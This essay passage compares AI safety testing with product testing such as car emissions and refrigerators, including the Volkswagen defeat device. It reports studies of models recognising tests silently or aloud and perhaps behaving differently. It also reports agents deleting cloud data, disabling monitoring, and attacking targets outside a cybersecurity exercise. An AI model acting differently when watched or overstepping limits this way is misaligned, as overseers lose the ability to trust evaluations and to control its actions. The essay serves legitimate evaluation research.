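Refrigerator makers have to test several units because individual units differ slightly. Exact copies of a model's weights don't differ, so testing a second copy of checkpoint 40 is the same as testing the first copy again.

What does vary is the prompt, the configuration and the random choice of words in each run, and a developer has to decide which of these to sample. Suppose Marlow 2's developer wants to know how often checkpoint 40 gives in to jailbreaks, and the true average is 10%. If it tries $P$ prompts and runs each one $R$ times, the standard error of the measured rate is

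$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{PR}}$$

Here $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts, some of which work much better than others, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Take 0.04 and 0.05 for these. With 50 prompts and 20 runs of each, the standard error is 2.9 points. With 1,000 prompts and one run of each, it is 0.9 points, for the same number of answers. Running the same few prompts again and again is a bit like testing one refrigerator many times. (Repeated runs are still useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular attack ever succeeds.)

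Companies that host a model can also reintroduce something like variation between units. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 also affected only some servers. A tester could therefore use the Department of Energy's method almost unchanged, by sending requests to randomly chosen hosts at random times.

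### No standard pattern of use

In a car's emissions test, the driver follows a cycle that prescribes the speed at every moment. No cycle matches everybody's driving, but people use cars for similar enough purposes that regulators can set a single one. People use a general-purpose model to write software, discuss a diagnosis or do their homework, and no regulator or industry body has set how much of each use a test should include.

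The mix of tasks can affect the overall error rate more than the choice of model does. If a model mishandles 0.1% of coding tasks and 2% of health conversations, its overall error rate is 0.29% for a company whose use is 90% coding and 10% health, and 1.05% for a company whose use is split evenly between the two.

Even within one subject, whether a model has improved can depend on the test. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional and 3.8 points lower on the older HealthBench. OpenAI links the drop to much shorter answers, which include fewer of the details that earn points on the older test. Whether the shorter answers are worse depends on what the reader wants from them.

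OpenAI has built something close to a driving cycle for one product, Codex. It took coding tasks that its employees had given Codex, removed the last turn from each conversation, and had a new model produce that turn in the ordinary Codex harness while another model simulated the tools. On 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

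These figures are real frequencies for a known population of tasks, which most safety tests can't provide. Many of OpenAI's other tests use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and the company warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. But the Codex simulation covers OpenAI's own staff, who may work differently from its customers. Usage also changes over time. OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in the simulated tasks than when it tested GPT-5.6, and concluded that the conversations themselves had changed.

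A developer could instead publish a separate rate for each kind of use and let customers weight the rates themselves. The EU similarly gives each car its own carbon dioxide value rather than assigning one value to the whole vehicle family.

### A random draw from the checkpoints

A tester needs a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be drawn, to take a random sample. The Department of Energy can draw refrigerators from a warehouse because customers would otherwise have bought them. Marlow 2's forty checkpoints also form a list, but customers get only checkpoint 40. A random draw would pick a checkpoint from before the assistant training nearly three times in four, and its score would not measure the performance of any model on sale.

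Restricting the draw to late checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because a single stage of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared how often three successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The rate was similar after training on example answers and after training on preferences between answers, but substantially higher after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who drew either earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the rate in the final one.

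Developers still have good reasons to test early checkpoints deliberately, such as finding out when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Random sampling is more useful for choosing requests, conversations and servers, because real lists of these exist and customers encounter all of them.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The rules for choosing a test car all assume that the car works the same way in the laboratory as on the road. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption in about 590,000 diesel cars it sold in the United States.

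The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. They realised that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to recognise an official test, which they could do because the driving cycles were public. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise the software cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

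Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. By 2014 they had changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test. They also made it check the steering wheel's angle, which barely changes when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies, and one of its engineers admitted to helping design the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*.

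Testing more cars in the laboratory would only have made the same wrong result more precise, because every diesel Volkswagen sold in the country had the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, instead hired West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. The university fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them on set routes in California (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). One Volkswagen exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Two of the three cars were also tested on rollers at California's laboratory, so the researchers could compare road and laboratory results directly (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*).

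California's regulator then tested cars itself and questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while the company blamed innocent technical problems. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A week later, the agency announced that it would screen for such devices.

### Models that notice a test

AI models can also recognise tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and most often measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In its Codex simulation, OpenAI found such remarks in 8.83% of Astra's trajectories (records of what the model thought and did on each task), 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original traffic was 0.75%, but that traffic came from a mixture of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect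 of the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol saw one real and one simulated trajectory and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated trajectory 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Other tests are easier for a model to recognise. Apollo Research found remarks about testing in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction, because such remarks were so common and it had so little time for testing.

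A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. The spontaneous remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen. The answers to the later question aren't conclusive either, since a model might work out that it was tested only when asked.

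To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear. None of the ten linear probes (simple classifiers that read the activity) or the two other families of methods they tried consistently beat chance.

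When a system prompt reminded the model of the rule, it added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the symbol to 14.8% of answers in a collection of conversations with real users. So it seems to have responded mostly to questions that looked like an exam. Other models may use different cues, but this one would have been bad at detecting safety tests.

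### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Volkswagen's rigged cars always behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, but a model that detects a test may behave just as it otherwise would. Its remarks about being tested therefore don't show on their own that a result is wrong.

OpenAI checked this by removing every task on which Astra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Sol had about 37% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% fewer on all 50,319 tasks. If GPT-6 Sol had looked better only because it behaved well whenever it mentioned a test, the gap should have shrunk. But the counts are small, with 42 flags against 66 across all tasks. If flags arise independently, the 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from roughly 6% to 57%, so OpenAI could easily have missed a moderate effect. The check also can't remove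 tasks on which a model recognised the test without saying so.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing what happens. Feng and colleagues identified 5,000 neurons, individual units in the network, that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it was being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks. In the open model QwQ-32B, it also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, which at first seems to prove that the model refuses more when it thinks it is being tested.

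But refusals also fell in runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test, and its remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Many of the same neurons pushed the model towards refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about testing stayed rare. Awareness and refusal therefore depend partly on the same neurons, so a researcher can disturb one while trying to change the other. Awareness that the model didn't express could still account for some of the remaining effect.

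Research on other models is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Another found that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can represent internally that it is being tested without saying so, and that this representation doesn't necessarily predict the size of its own effect on the output.

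If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could even be too pessimistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, it might be less dangerous in practice than the test suggests. But the institute notes that models from other companies have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits. A more explicit ban on internet access reduced the count to 2 of 500 runs.

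The Volkswagen case is a useful warning, but it is a poor guide to why a language model might behave differently under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software with two modes and knew which one would run during the regulator's tests. A language model can learn from its training data to recognise tests, without anyone at the developer intending this or knowing its effect. An honest developer could therefore publish a misleading score, and investigators who looked only for intent or a hidden switch would miss the cause.

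The remedy is similar, though. Testers can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as the university did on California's roads. They can also avoid tests that could have appeared in a model's training. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra follows restrictions after the model's training was complete, so Astra can't have trained on them. It may still detect that they look artificial.

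### Who can get hold of the product

West Virginia University could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission and without much money. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,387. Anyone testing a closed AI model must send requests to the developer's servers, under the developer's terms. The developer can see which account the requests come from and can close that account.

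In July 2025 Anthropic cut off API access for OpenAI, a large customer, under a clause about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so an academic might well be treated differently, but couldn't be sure of that from reading the clause.

Even invited testers see only what the developer provides. Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it didn't have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Access can also end altogether. A researcher can still buy a used 2012 Passat to test, but Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

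Developers can fairly reply that they give some outsiders more access than carmakers ever gave their critics, including unreleased checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and that an ordinary API account costs less than a car. Testing an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to buying a car and testing it, because anyone with the hardware can run the model without telling the developer. But outsiders still can't test a closed model the way the university tested Volkswagen's cars, choosing the product, the route and the timing without the maker's knowledge or help.

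### What exact copies make possible

In some ways a model is much easier to test than a car. A developer can store the exact version it tested, identify it with a content hash, and test it again five years later, while a car wears out. The developer can also change only the system prompt, rerun the test, and then change the prompt back.

It can also give two models the same situation, whereas no one can send two cars through the same traffic at the same moment. OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 conversations, starting both models from the same point in each, so differences between the tasks couldn't favour either model.

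Cheap repetition also weakens the main reason for sampling. Regulators accept a few test cars because every test takes a driver, a laboratory and several hours. An AI developer can run its automated tests on every product it sells and on every update, and keep the careful selection of representatives for tests that need experts or volunteers. The table shows which practices are worth borrowing on those terms:

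| Practice elsewhere | Assumption it needs | Does AI meet it? | What developers and testers can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the worst version (US car exhaust) | Engineers can predict which version is worst | Sometimes for abilities, rarely for tendencies | A bounding case for one ability, with a wide margin below the threshold |
| Test the extremes (drug shelf life, EU carbon dioxide) | Versions in the middle fall between them | Not reliably | Automated tests of the middle versions too |
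| Draw units at random (refrigerators) | Units differ, and buyers get one of those in the frame | Not for copies or checkpoints | Random prompts, conversations, hosts and times, with confidence limits |
| Follow a standard cycle (cars) | People use the product in broadly similar ways | No | Replays of real conversations, and a separate rate for each use |
| Review some files from each group (medical devices) | One quality system produces similar work throughout | Partly | A covering set that changes from one round to the next |
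| Rely on laboratory results (cars) | The product behaves the same when tested | Uncertain | New tests after training, and comparisons with real use |
| Buy the product and check it (cars, refrigerators) | Outsiders can get it without the maker's help | Yes for open weights, only partly for closed models | Access that the developer can't withdraw because of a bad result |
| Deliver the system that was tested (computing benchmarks) | Outsiders can identify that system later | Technically possible, but closed providers don't offer it | Fixed version names, content hashes and a deadline for release |
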